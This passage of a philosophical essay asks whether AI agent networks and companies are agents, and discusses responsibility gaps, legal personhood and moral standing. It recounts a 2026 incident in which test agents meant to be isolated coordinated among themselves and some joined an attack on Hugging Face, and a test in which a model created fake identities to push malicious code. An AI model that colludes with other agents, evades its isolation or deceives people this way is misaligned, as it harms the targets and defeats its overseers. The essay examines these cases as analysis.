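List also points out that a firm's attitudes depend at every moment on what its members think and do, whereas a robot's designers only helped to cause its attitudes. Anyone who calls a firm an agent therefore has to show that this adds something to a description of its members, but no one has to show the same about a robot and its designers. A network of AI agents is like the firm in this respect, because its attitudes, if it has any, depend on those of the programs in it. It can also face the discursive dilemma, since the majority votes of three programs on duty, breach and liability can contradict each other as easily as those of three judges.

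### An organisation nobody planned

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the records. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) uses their findings to ask what kind of thing the agents had formed, and calls it "the Board".

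The agents divided the labour. Some coordinated, some recruited, some ran experiments and some were in charge of a shared resource. One early organiser passed its accumulated work to another agent, which then assigned many tasks. This second agent tried to delegate instead of controlling everything, and the agents it assigned tasks to often delegated further. The second agent was the most visible coordinator but not the main one in the attack, and no agent led the whole group.

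They also developed conventions. An agent could mark itself as the owner of a resource, or use words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to pause or end an operation. No experimenter had supplied these conventions. Each agent copied how others used a word, which made the convention more stable for the next agent.

Some agents took risks for the group by running experiments that could crash or end their own runs but would produce information useful to others. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their own budget left. One agent promised to take part, and its written reasoning included "We should obey collective." It then asked for a delay. After another agent reminded it of its commitment, its reasoning ended with "We'll honor."

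Grinbaum calls this "self-transcendence", meaning that individuals produce a social order that then constrains them as if it came from outside. An agent that arrived late had to take account of existing conventions, projects and promises that it hadn't chosen.

He concludes that the Board had "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". It had different roles, outlasted individual agents and affected what they did, which made it more than an aggregate. But it fell short of corporate agency because its membership kept changing, it had no single procedure for reaching decisions, and it had no institution for holding the whole group responsible.

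### An agent or a coalition?

The best evidence for a collective agent is that projects outlived the agents that started them, since a successor could take over when a coordinator disappeared. Bratman denied that two people on a walk are together the subject of an intention, partly because they share so little. The Board, by contrast, had many connected projects, and an observer trying to predict what would happen next might have learned more from the state of a project than from the plans of whichever agent was working on it.

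The group's members also took its expectations into account. To explain why the reluctant agent went ahead with the experiment, we need to know what it had promised and what others expected of it, as well as its original task. Grinbaum infers that an explanation in terms of a single agent is always incomplete.

This is true, but an explanation in terms of several agents may still be complete. One agent made a promise and another held it to that promise, much as Sue holds Jack to their walk. Grinbaum doesn't claim that the Board is irreducible to its members, and he compares its autonomy to that of queues and markets. A queue constrains everyone who joins it but doesn't want anything. Self-transcendence therefore explains how a group can bind its members, but it doesn't show that the group is an agent.

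A coalition might explain everything the agents did. They were taking part in the same kind of evaluation and seem to have had similar aims, so each could benefit from what the others found out. An agent with little budget left had little to lose by risking its run, but also little to gain, since it might not be around to use the results. Training could still have given it a habit of cooperating. Grinbaum notes that the agents had learned words such as "commitment" and "sacrifice" from human writing, and they may have learned to keep promises in the same way. Such a habit would be a disposition of each agent rather than a goal of the group.

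The quotations about obeying the collective are weaker evidence than they seem. AI agents can write down one reason and act because of something else, so Grinbaum treats their written reasoning as a record of stated reasons, not a reliable report of what caused their behaviour. The investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts to analyse and delegated much of the work to AI systems. Nobody knows how typical the selected exchanges are, and some agents disobeyed the group. The survival of projects is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what any agent wrote about its motives.

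Press reports add nothing to this evidence. Reuters wrote of a "swarm", and Gizmodo described a "hierarchical quasi-government" and a hive mind. Grinbaum's explanation is that nobody can read 70,000 messages, so writers describe many small acts by many agents as one act by "the collective". He compares this with an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels become a group by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon, and he calls the invention of such a founding scene a "Hermon moment". The investigators found no founding act in the records. Grinbaum thinks the reporters named a real structure, but they could have used the same words for a coalition.

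### What each theory implies about the Board

The Board partly meets List's three conditions for agency. Its stored work represented how things stood, its projects had aims, and its members acted on both. But an agent has to combine its beliefs and goals, and the Board had no procedure for doing so. If two coordinators pursued incompatible projects, the group might not notice. About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join the attack, so a smaller team with one project may be a better candidate for agency than the whole network.

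Researchers can't yet use the predictability theory to answer this question. The test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose requires a model that predicts what the group would do if someone changed its situation, and the records show only what happened once. Researchers would have to run similar groups many times, with different incentives or without certain members, and compare a model of the group as one agent with a model of it as a coalition.

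Huebner's account of inner organisation gives more support to the view that the Board was an agent. The Board had specialised parts, and its conventions resemble the limited code that he calls a "trading language". It also wasn't the tool of a few powerful members. Rupert would reply that the individual agents did all the thinking. This objection assumes that the individual agents can think, so people who doubt that a program has beliefs can't use it. But they are also unlikely to accept that 1,200 such programs have beliefs together.

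Enactivists can rule out the Board more quickly. According to Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), Barandiaran and Almendros applied the enactive conditions to current language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and concluded that these models aren't agents. The Board also had no known needs of its own. Some of its members risked their runs for it, as guards risk their lives for an ant colony, but OpenAI supplied everything that kept it running.

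If agents must be answerable to reasons, the evidence is mixed. The members demanded reasons from one another and enforced promises. According to Grinbaum, some took their concerns to the group instead of to humans and treated it as a "reasonable authority". But members can be answerable to one another without the group being answerable to anyone. Pettit requires a group to authorise a voice to speak for it, and the Board had none. An outsider who persuaded one coordinator to stop could not have been sure that the others would stop too.

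The records contain no evidence that the Board was conscious. Grinbaum denies that even the Board's members have a phenomenal self, and an organisation with roles and promises can work without one.

### Guessing a number together

Laboratory experiments can address how to tell an integrated group from a collection of programs, a question that the records of July 2026 leave open. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl 2025) tested groups of ten AI agents with a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

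To do well at this game, the agents need to respond differently from one another. If all ten raise their guesses by 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot. If they always name the same number as one another, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 503.

Riedl ran 600 groups of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 200 with each of three sets of instructions. The first set only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

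One of his measures compares the whole group with its parts:

*S* = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − (*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ; *V*′))

*V* and *V*′ are the group's errors in one round and the next, and *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the agents' individual contributions. *I*(*A*; *B*) is the number of bits by which knowing *A* reduces our uncertainty about *B*. If *S* is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' contributions do when we add up what each predicts separately.

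For example, suppose two switches are equally likely to match or not, and a machine flips either both or neither every minute. If we know whether they match now, we know whether they will match next, which is 1 bit of information. Knowing the position of only one switch doesn't help us predict whether they will match, so each switch contributes 0 bits, and *S* is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. However, if several parts carry the same information, the formula subtracts it several times, so *S* can be negative even for an integrated group.

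| | Game only | With personas | With personas and the instruction to think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the whole predict more than its parts? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do agents settle into different roles? | Least | More | Most |
| Does the behaviour of three agents predict the group's next error? | No | No | Yes |

Riedl concludes that only the third set of instructions produced stable groups whose members complemented each other in pursuing the goal. He describes such a group as an integrated, goal-directed unit. He found similar patterns with three other capable models, but agents based on a much smaller model largely failed to coordinate.

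Several details weaken the result as evidence of collective agency. When Riedl tested each group separately for a positive *S*, only about 3.5% were significant at the usual 5% level, no more than we would expect by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups. In the third condition, three agents together predicted hardly anything that the best pair among them didn't. Riedl suggests that the agents became aligned because they all responded to the same feedback, not because they formed more complex connections. The third set of instructions also didn't significantly raise the success rate. Groups did better when their members both shared information and complemented one another, but neither was enough by itself.

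Every agent's instructions also included the group's goal. The experiment shows that thinking about others can turn ten separate guessers into a better-organised team, but it doesn't show that the team has any goal its members lack. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition or consciousness, because the same kind of structure occurs in simple systems such as spreading infections.

### Conventions without a convener

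The conventions of July 2026 also have a laboratory counterpart. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 agents in a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and its instructions don't mention a larger population.

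Each population came to use a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, although nobody had rewarded them for doing so.

Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them. In the clearest example, agents based on one model chose between Q and M. They chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, which is consistent with no preference. In their third they chose it 56.3% of the time, and populations of these agents tended to settle on M.

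Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the agents responded to their memories. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M with probability 0.85, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q with probability only 0.45. So the collective bias came from the individual agents, but testing an agent without memories couldn't reveal it. This supports List and Pettit's point that we can't always infer a group's attitude on a question from its members' attitudes on that question. It also supports the reducer, since the agents' dispositions explain the result once we know how they respond to every history.

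The researchers also added agents that always used a rival letter. Overturning an established convention took between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. With one model, the population abandoned the less favoured letter even without these added agents. A pattern of stable and unstable states explains this movement, as it does when a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl, though we could also describe the population as preferring M and returning to it whenever it can. People who speak the same language share far more conventions than these agents did, but that doesn't make them a single agent.

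Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by Flint Ashery and colleagues, points out that the models, when asked, assumed they were playing with a single partner. With a single partner, the best strategy is to stick to the first letter that works. If every agent had followed it rigidly, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the population would never have agreed. This is a good reply to the claim that the agents reproduced a known outcome, but it does not prove that their training played no part.

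### One model, many copies

The people in a human group are distinct before they join it, but AI agents may be copies of a single model, so it isn't obvious how many agents there are to begin with. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares this with Pando, an aspen grove in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks that grow from one root system. Each trunk seems to be an individual, since cutting it down leaves the others standing, but the whole grove may also be a single organism.

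Kulveit lists several things that we could count as one AI:

- A single conversation, in which the AI's behaviour adapts to what has happened so far.
- A model, with all the conversations that run on it.
- A family of models, if developers keep updating it but preserve its name and character.
- A character, which developers could recreate in a different model by further training. One model can also support several characters.
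- All current AI systems together, if similar training leads them to act alike.

A reader's comment on *The Pando Problem* suggests another candidate, a team of subagents that leave notes for one another. The subagents may run on different models, and the team resembles an organisation.

The training process can also change where we draw the boundaries between agents. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes two copies of one model that each solve part of a maths problem and receive a reward only if their combined work succeeds, so each has an incentive to help the other. Developers could also let two different models take turns and train them as if they were a single player. Both pairs share a reward, but the copies also share a model, while the two different models share a context.

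Two copies of a program can be separate agents in List's sense. If two copies of a chess program play each other, one is trying to win with White and the other with Black. A single agent with both goals would be working against itself, so it makes more sense to count the copies as two agents. Copies of a model in separate conversations also have different information. One may have promised a user to finish a report, while another has no record of the promise and can't keep it. The belief-and-goal theory therefore suggests counting each run of the model as an agent, unless the runs share information and goals closely enough to act as one.

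Copies have an unusual advantage when they need to act alike. In the Hi-Lo game, two players do best if both choose High, less well if both choose Low, and worst if their choices differ. Two copies with the same information can each infer that the other will choose as it does. That leaves only the two matching outcomes, so both choose High. Kulveit argues that similar systems could coordinate this way without communicating, because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. This makes a set of copies easier to predict as one agent.

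Copies lose this advantage when they need to act differently. In Riedl's guessing game, ten agents that always made the same choice could never reach 503. Some would have to choose differently from the others, much as people in an organisation are assigned different jobs. So similarity can make copies act together without making them a well-organised group.

Whether copies could form a collective agent also depends on how we count them, since the parts of a collective agent must be agents. If the copies are so closely integrated that none has its own beliefs and goals, they could form only a single agent with many parts, as a body's cells may.

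### A map of possible agents

Fourie offers a way to classify these cases. He asks whether an agent is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations:

| | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Conventional | Conventional |
| Human collective, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| Individual non-human, such as a single AI system | Controversial | Controversial |
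| Non-human collective, such as a corporation | Contested | Conventional |

Corporations count as non-human because the law ascribes agency to the corporation itself and not only to its members. A network of AI agents would therefore go in the same row. In Fourie's scheme, the moral agency of a single AI system is controversial, but that of a network would be merely contested. This is odd, because adding programs shouldn't make moral agency easier to achieve. The ratings in this row come from debates about organisations whose members are human, so we can't simply transfer them to networks without human members.

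The same caution applies to legal agency. Fourie defines it as the ability of legal persons to create, change or end rights and duties through their actions. A corporation has this ability because the law makes it a legal person, and no law had made the Board one.

The scheme also has no separate category for agents that are neither moral nor legal. Fourie reads List's work as concerned mainly with moral agency, but List thinks that many animals are intentional agents without being responsible for anything. If the Board was an agent at all, it was probably one of this simpler kind.

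### Groups of people and programs

Most organisations that use AI agents also have human members. Groups that combine humans and AI were one of the two themes of *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop the Institute for Ethics in AI held at Oxford in July 2025. The other was analogies between AI and group agents. The organisers asked whether AI systems could be members of group agents and how this would affect a group's obligations and responsibility. The programme included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy.

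The answer to the first question depends on what membership is. Suppose a paint company gives a program one of the three votes on its safety committee. On Lewis-Martin's account, the program is part of the committee if it performs one of the activities that keep the committee going. For Gilbert, members must openly express readiness to be committed together. A program can produce the right words, but it is unclear whether they would express readiness. If they don't, the two people on the committee are jointly committed to using the program, just as they might be to following a coin toss.

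Suppose the company replaces the other two members as well. For List, the committee can still be an agent if it continues to form beliefs, pursue goals and act on them. If it was a collective agent before, it remains one as long as the programs are agents too. Someone who thinks that only the human members grasped reasons will say that the company has lost something essential, even if every decision stays the same.

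Replacing members with programs could also weaken one objection and strengthen another. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument from members' control becomes weaker if programs carry out the group's acts without continuous human control. Hakli and Mäkelä would then have to rely more on their claim that engineers gave the programs their goals. Baddorf's objection that accountability requires empathy becomes stronger. If a program that feels nothing replaces the safety officer who visits the injured, the company can no longer act on her empathy.

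## What changes if one theory is chosen over another?

People who disagree about whether a company is an agent can still work for it, buy from it and predict its prices. Their disagreement matters when someone must take the blame for harm the company has done, or when someone claims that the company itself can be wronged. It matters less than one might expect when a legislature decides what can own property or be sued.

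### Blame that nobody seems to deserve

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the ferry company was careless at every level. Yet, as List recounts, nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. List adopts a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, on which there is a gap if three things are true:

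- Something that can act, but that we don't treat as responsible, does a certain thing.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- If an ordinary human being had done it, that person would have been responsible.

On this definition, the theory of agency affects whether there is a gap. If the ferry company was an agent, people assigned too little blame for what it did. If it wasn't, only its managers and crew acted, and any harm their faults don't account for is bad luck, like storm damage.

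Pettit's best-known example of a gap is the vote on the safety device. These are the three workers' ballots:

| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Is the loss of pay bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Worker B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Company | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose the spouses of the poorer workers complain that the decision is unfair. Each worker can say that he was against it and couldn't foresee how the votes would combine. Pettit concludes that the spouses can blame only the company.

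Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that he has left out something important. They hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if they chose autonomously, their conduct helped to cause the outcome, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A ballot helps to cause a result if some set of the actual ballots was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without that ballot. All three ballots meet this test. For example, if A had voted no on every question, only B would have called the danger serious, and the workers would have kept their pay rise.

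A didn't know how the others would vote, so Braham and van Hees ask whether a different ballot would have given him a better chance of not contributing. Suppose he thought each colleague equally likely to vote yes or no on each question. If he votes honestly, the company gives up the pay rise when both colleagues call the loss bearable and at least one says yes to each of the other questions. This happens in 9 of the 64 equally likely combinations of their votes (1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4). In one of those nine, both colleagues say yes to everything, so A's ballot isn't needed. His chance of contributing is therefore 8/64, or one in eight, compared with zero if he votes no on everything.

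So if A could reasonably have voted no to claims he believed, the others could have too, and all three are responsible. Otherwise, none of them is. Braham and van Hees think strategic voting is easier to justify when people disagree about interests than when experts assess facts. The workers' votes involved both interests and facts. It seems harsh to blame A for refusing to deny a danger he thought was real, but he could have asked for another vote once he saw the result. Frank Hindriks suggests that members can instead be responsible because they made a mistake. If the loss of pay was plainly unbearable, B and C were mistaken to call it bearable.

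### Responsibility in pieces

Some procedures can leave nobody responsible even if strategic voting is always acceptable. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) show this in *The problem of no hands*, but they also prove that, under the same assumption, the procedure in cases like the workers' always leaves someone responsible. The same is true of any procedure with a similar structure, in which more support for a criterion never counts against the decision.

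Suppose four people assess a job candidate's research and teaching and postpone the decision if she meets exactly one of the two standards. Research needs at least two yes votes, and teaching needs at least three. To avoid a delay, two members vote yes on both and the other two vote no on both. She passes on research and fails on teaching, so they postpone the decision. If each member thought the others equally likely to vote either way, each of these ballots carried a one-in-two chance of delay, and no other ballot would have lowered it. In that case, the delay happened even though every member did what they could to prevent it.

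Even when responsibility isn't missing, it may be divided unevenly. Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation* describes a hiring committee choosing between Ben and Alice, who work on social choice theory, and Charlie, who works on econometrics. The chair breaks a tie by voting for Ben. Those who voted for Alice are responsible for appointing a social choice theorist but not for appointing a man, while the reverse is true of those who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

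Braham and van Hees prove that this problem is general. If there are at least three possible outcomes and nobody can force whichever outcome they like, no procedure can guarantee both that every feature of the outcome has somebody responsible for it and that everyone responsible is responsible for the same features. They would rather accept uneven responsibility than outcomes for which nobody is responsible.

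Their account also spreads responsibility widely. People in Florida who voted for Ralph Nader in the 2000 presidential election share responsibility for George W. Bush's victory, even though most of them strongly opposed him, because a vote for Al Gore would have given them a better chance of not contributing to it.

Braham and van Hees concede that their case against responsibility gaps is less convincing outside committees. Two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where may go to different, equally likely places. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet. Employees in different departments could fail to coordinate in a similar way, with worse results.

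Their account also doesn't measure how much responsibility each person bears. This matters because many alleged gaps are shortfalls, in which some individuals are clearly responsible but their combined responsibility seems too small for the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, gives the examples of the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Mount Erebus plane crash. Every member of an organisation could bear some responsibility without the members bearing enough between them. But blame may not have to match the size of the harm, since a small lapse can cause a disaster. The argument for blaming a company is stronger if the company was seriously at fault and no individual was.

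### Does blaming the company let people off?

Pettit worries that if we never hold groups responsible, people will organise themselves so that nobody can be blamed. The opposite worry is that if we do hold groups responsible, managers will use the company to avoid blame. List again answers that members remain responsible for their own part in what a group does.

This answer works in principle, but investigators have limited time and may stop pursuing a company's managers once the company settles. Penalties on a company also fall on people. If the workers' company has to compensate the spouses, the money will come from the three workers who own it, and so partly from the spouses' own households. In a large firm, a fine may cost shareholders and junior staff more than it costs the managers who made the decision. List reports a reviewer's suggestion that professional rules should also bar individuals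 guilty of bad conduct from practising.

Whatever theory of agency they accept, investigators have to find out who knew what and who could have acted. The theory affects what they can say about any responsibility that individuals don't account for. A realist about group agents can blame a company for it if the company could recognise and respond to reasons. Someone who thinks only individuals act can require the company to pay and change its procedures, but can't literally blame it.

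### Legal persons

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law. Fourie quotes a description of legal personhood as a "formal and neutral legal device". A newborn child is a legal person, although she can't sign a contract or answer for a crime. A corporation is one too, so it can own property, employ people and sue. A university could hardly function without these powers, and that is reason enough to grant them without first establishing that it has beliefs, needs or experiences.

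The European Parliament took the same practical approach to machines in 2017, when it recommended that the European Commission consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, making them responsible for making good any damage they caused. List reports that supporters compared this to the status of corporations and said it would allow robots to be insured individually. Critics such as Noel Sharkey replied that manufacturers wanted to escape responsibility for their machines. List thinks manufacturers could still be held responsible, as directors can be even though their company is a legal person.

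The Parliament changed its position in its 2020 resolution on civil liability, which describes AI systems as having no legal personality. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Both laws also exclude animals, but corporations remain legal persons in both states. The legislators were deciding who should be able to hold rights and duties rather than which things can act.

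A court can also hold someone liable for what an AI system does without deciding whether the system understands anything. A reviewer of List's paper points out that negligence depends on whether conduct met an objective standard, and that employers are often liable for what their employees do at work. Similarly, if a hospital's diagnostic system acts unreasonably, a court could hold the hospital liable.

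Theories of agency may matter more in criminal law, because many offences require intent. But legislators can avoid the question there too, for instance by treating a senior manager's intent as the company's.

Fourie expects that holding developers or their companies liable won't always be enough, because advanced systems may pursue goals that nobody gave them. In one test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Fourie therefore wants to keep open the possibility of legal agency for individual AI systems, without assuming that they are moral agents. This fits the history of legal personhood, but it leaves practical questions unanswered, such as who would pay damages. A system with no money can't pay them, and if its developer has to fund it, the victim could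 have sued the developer instead.

### A licence for autonomous machines

List proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes uses, such as driving, medicine and war. Regulators should allow an autonomous system only if it is fit to be held responsible itself or an arrangement transfers full responsibility to its legal representatives. In either case, it may also need assets or insurance to cover compensation. He proposes a similar rule for companies, which would have to show that they can make and act on moral judgments before operating in such settings.

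List argues for moral machines on the grounds that engineers can't foresee every choice. A self-driving car might have to damage a parked vehicle or mildly injure its own passengers to avoid hitting a child. Engineers could program moral rules into the car, which makes its behaviour easier to verify but requires them to write the rules down. Or they could train it on thousands of situations paired with the right response, which may capture moral judgment better but is harder to check in advance. If neither method is realistic, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they weren't at fault, so that nobody can escape liability by blaming the algorithm.

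A published comment, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that the demand for moral machines is too burdensome. Doctors often misdiagnose patients, so a system that makes fewer mistakes could save many lives without being a moral agent, and regulators could monitor it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. List can reply that his rule wouldn't ban the system as long as somebody accepted liability for it. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the transfer of liability is fair.

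The comment objects to transferring liability for harm caused by an AI system to a person. List introduced the idea of responsibility gaps because the people involved may not be fully responsible for the harm, so it seems odd to make one of them fully liable. There is also no obvious person to choose. Programmers may lose contact with a system that continues to learn after they sell it, and a hospital can't notice every change in its behaviour. A company's directors, by contrast, help to make up the company and have accepted certain legal duties. The most plausible transfer would hold a company's representatives liable for its products under existing rules, but that rule isn't specific to AI, and its justification comes from what we already think about the responsibility of companies.

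The comment's objection is strongest if liability implies blame. If liability only determines who pays, it may be fair for a hospital that benefits from a risky system to bear the cost, even if it did nothing wrong. The comment's alternative is no-fault insurance, in which a fund compensates every patient whom medical AI harms and nobody is held liable. But careless manufacturers would have little financial reason to improve if they paid no more into the fund than careful ones.

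The theory of group agency makes little difference to these arrangements if their purpose is compensation, because anything with legal personality and enough money can pay. It matters if the purpose is to ensure that someone is truly answerable. If companies can't be responsible in their own right, transferring responsibility from the machine to the company that made it still leaves it with something that can't bear it.

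### Do companies count for their own sake?

Moral standing is the property of mattering morally for one's own sake. A person who smashes a vase may wrong its owner, but she doesn't wrong the vase. Some views of standing have a surprising implication for companies:

1. Anything that has goals has an interest in achieving them.
2. Such interests count morally for their own sake.
3. Some companies have goals of their own.
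4. So these companies have interests that count for their own sake.

Many people find the conclusion absurd and infer that at least one premise is false. If the conclusion were true, closing a company could wrong the company itself, even if its staff, owners and customers all agreed to close it. An entrepreneur who founded a hundred firms could create a hundred new entities with moral claims. Some critics would reject the third premise and say that only the members have goals. But even if the conclusion is absurd, we can't infer from that which premise is false. We could equally conclude that companies have goals but no interests that count morally.

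Others accept the conclusion. List cites Kenneth Silver, who argued in 2018 that corporations should have a certain moral status. A defender can say that a firm's interest in growing could be real and still matter far less than a worker's interest in safety. A firm that votes to dissolve itself through its own procedures may have consented to its dissolution. And a hundred firms that only carry out their founder's wishes have no goals of their own, so they add no interests that need to be weighed.

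These answers make the conclusion less alarming, but they don't explain why it is bad for a company to fail if nothing can feel good or bad to it. A chess program also has a goal, and few people think switching it off mid-game wrongs it. Enactivists could say that needs matter, not just goals. This would exclude the chess program but include bacteria and probably ant colonies. Corporations would be included only if they have needs of their own.

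List instead proposes that standing requires phenomenal consciousness, or at least the potential for it. He doesn't want to require being human, because that would be arbitrary and would exclude great apes. Babies, comatose patients who may recover and many animals meet his condition, but companies don't, assuming they have no experiences. In his view, consciousness is only a necessary condition, so even a conscious group wouldn't automatically have the same rights as a person.

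List can therefore regard a company as an agent, and even as a responsible one, without thinking that it matters for its own sake. The company would then have duties to others, but nobody would have duties to it for its own sake. This combination is unfamiliar but not contradictory, since we accept the reverse for babies, who have rights but no duties. List's view also shows that a theory of agency doesn't by itself settle who has moral standing. Someone who thinks every agent must be conscious will deny that most groups are agents or have moral standing, while List denies only that they have moral standing.

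List would still give companies limited, "derivative" rights, which we grant because they benefit beings that matter for their own sake. A university's right to own buildings is derivative because it helps the university teach people. A human right, by contrast, rests on the importance of the person who has it. List applies the same test to AI systems, and suspects that they shouldn't have such rights while their autonomy and abilities are limited.

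The test also applies to disputed corporate rights. In *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court gave companies relatively broad rights to spend money on political speech. On List's view, whether companies should have these rights depends on how the spending affects people, for instance by informing voters or drowning out other voices. Those effects are the same whether a company is an agent, a fiction or a convenient name for its members.
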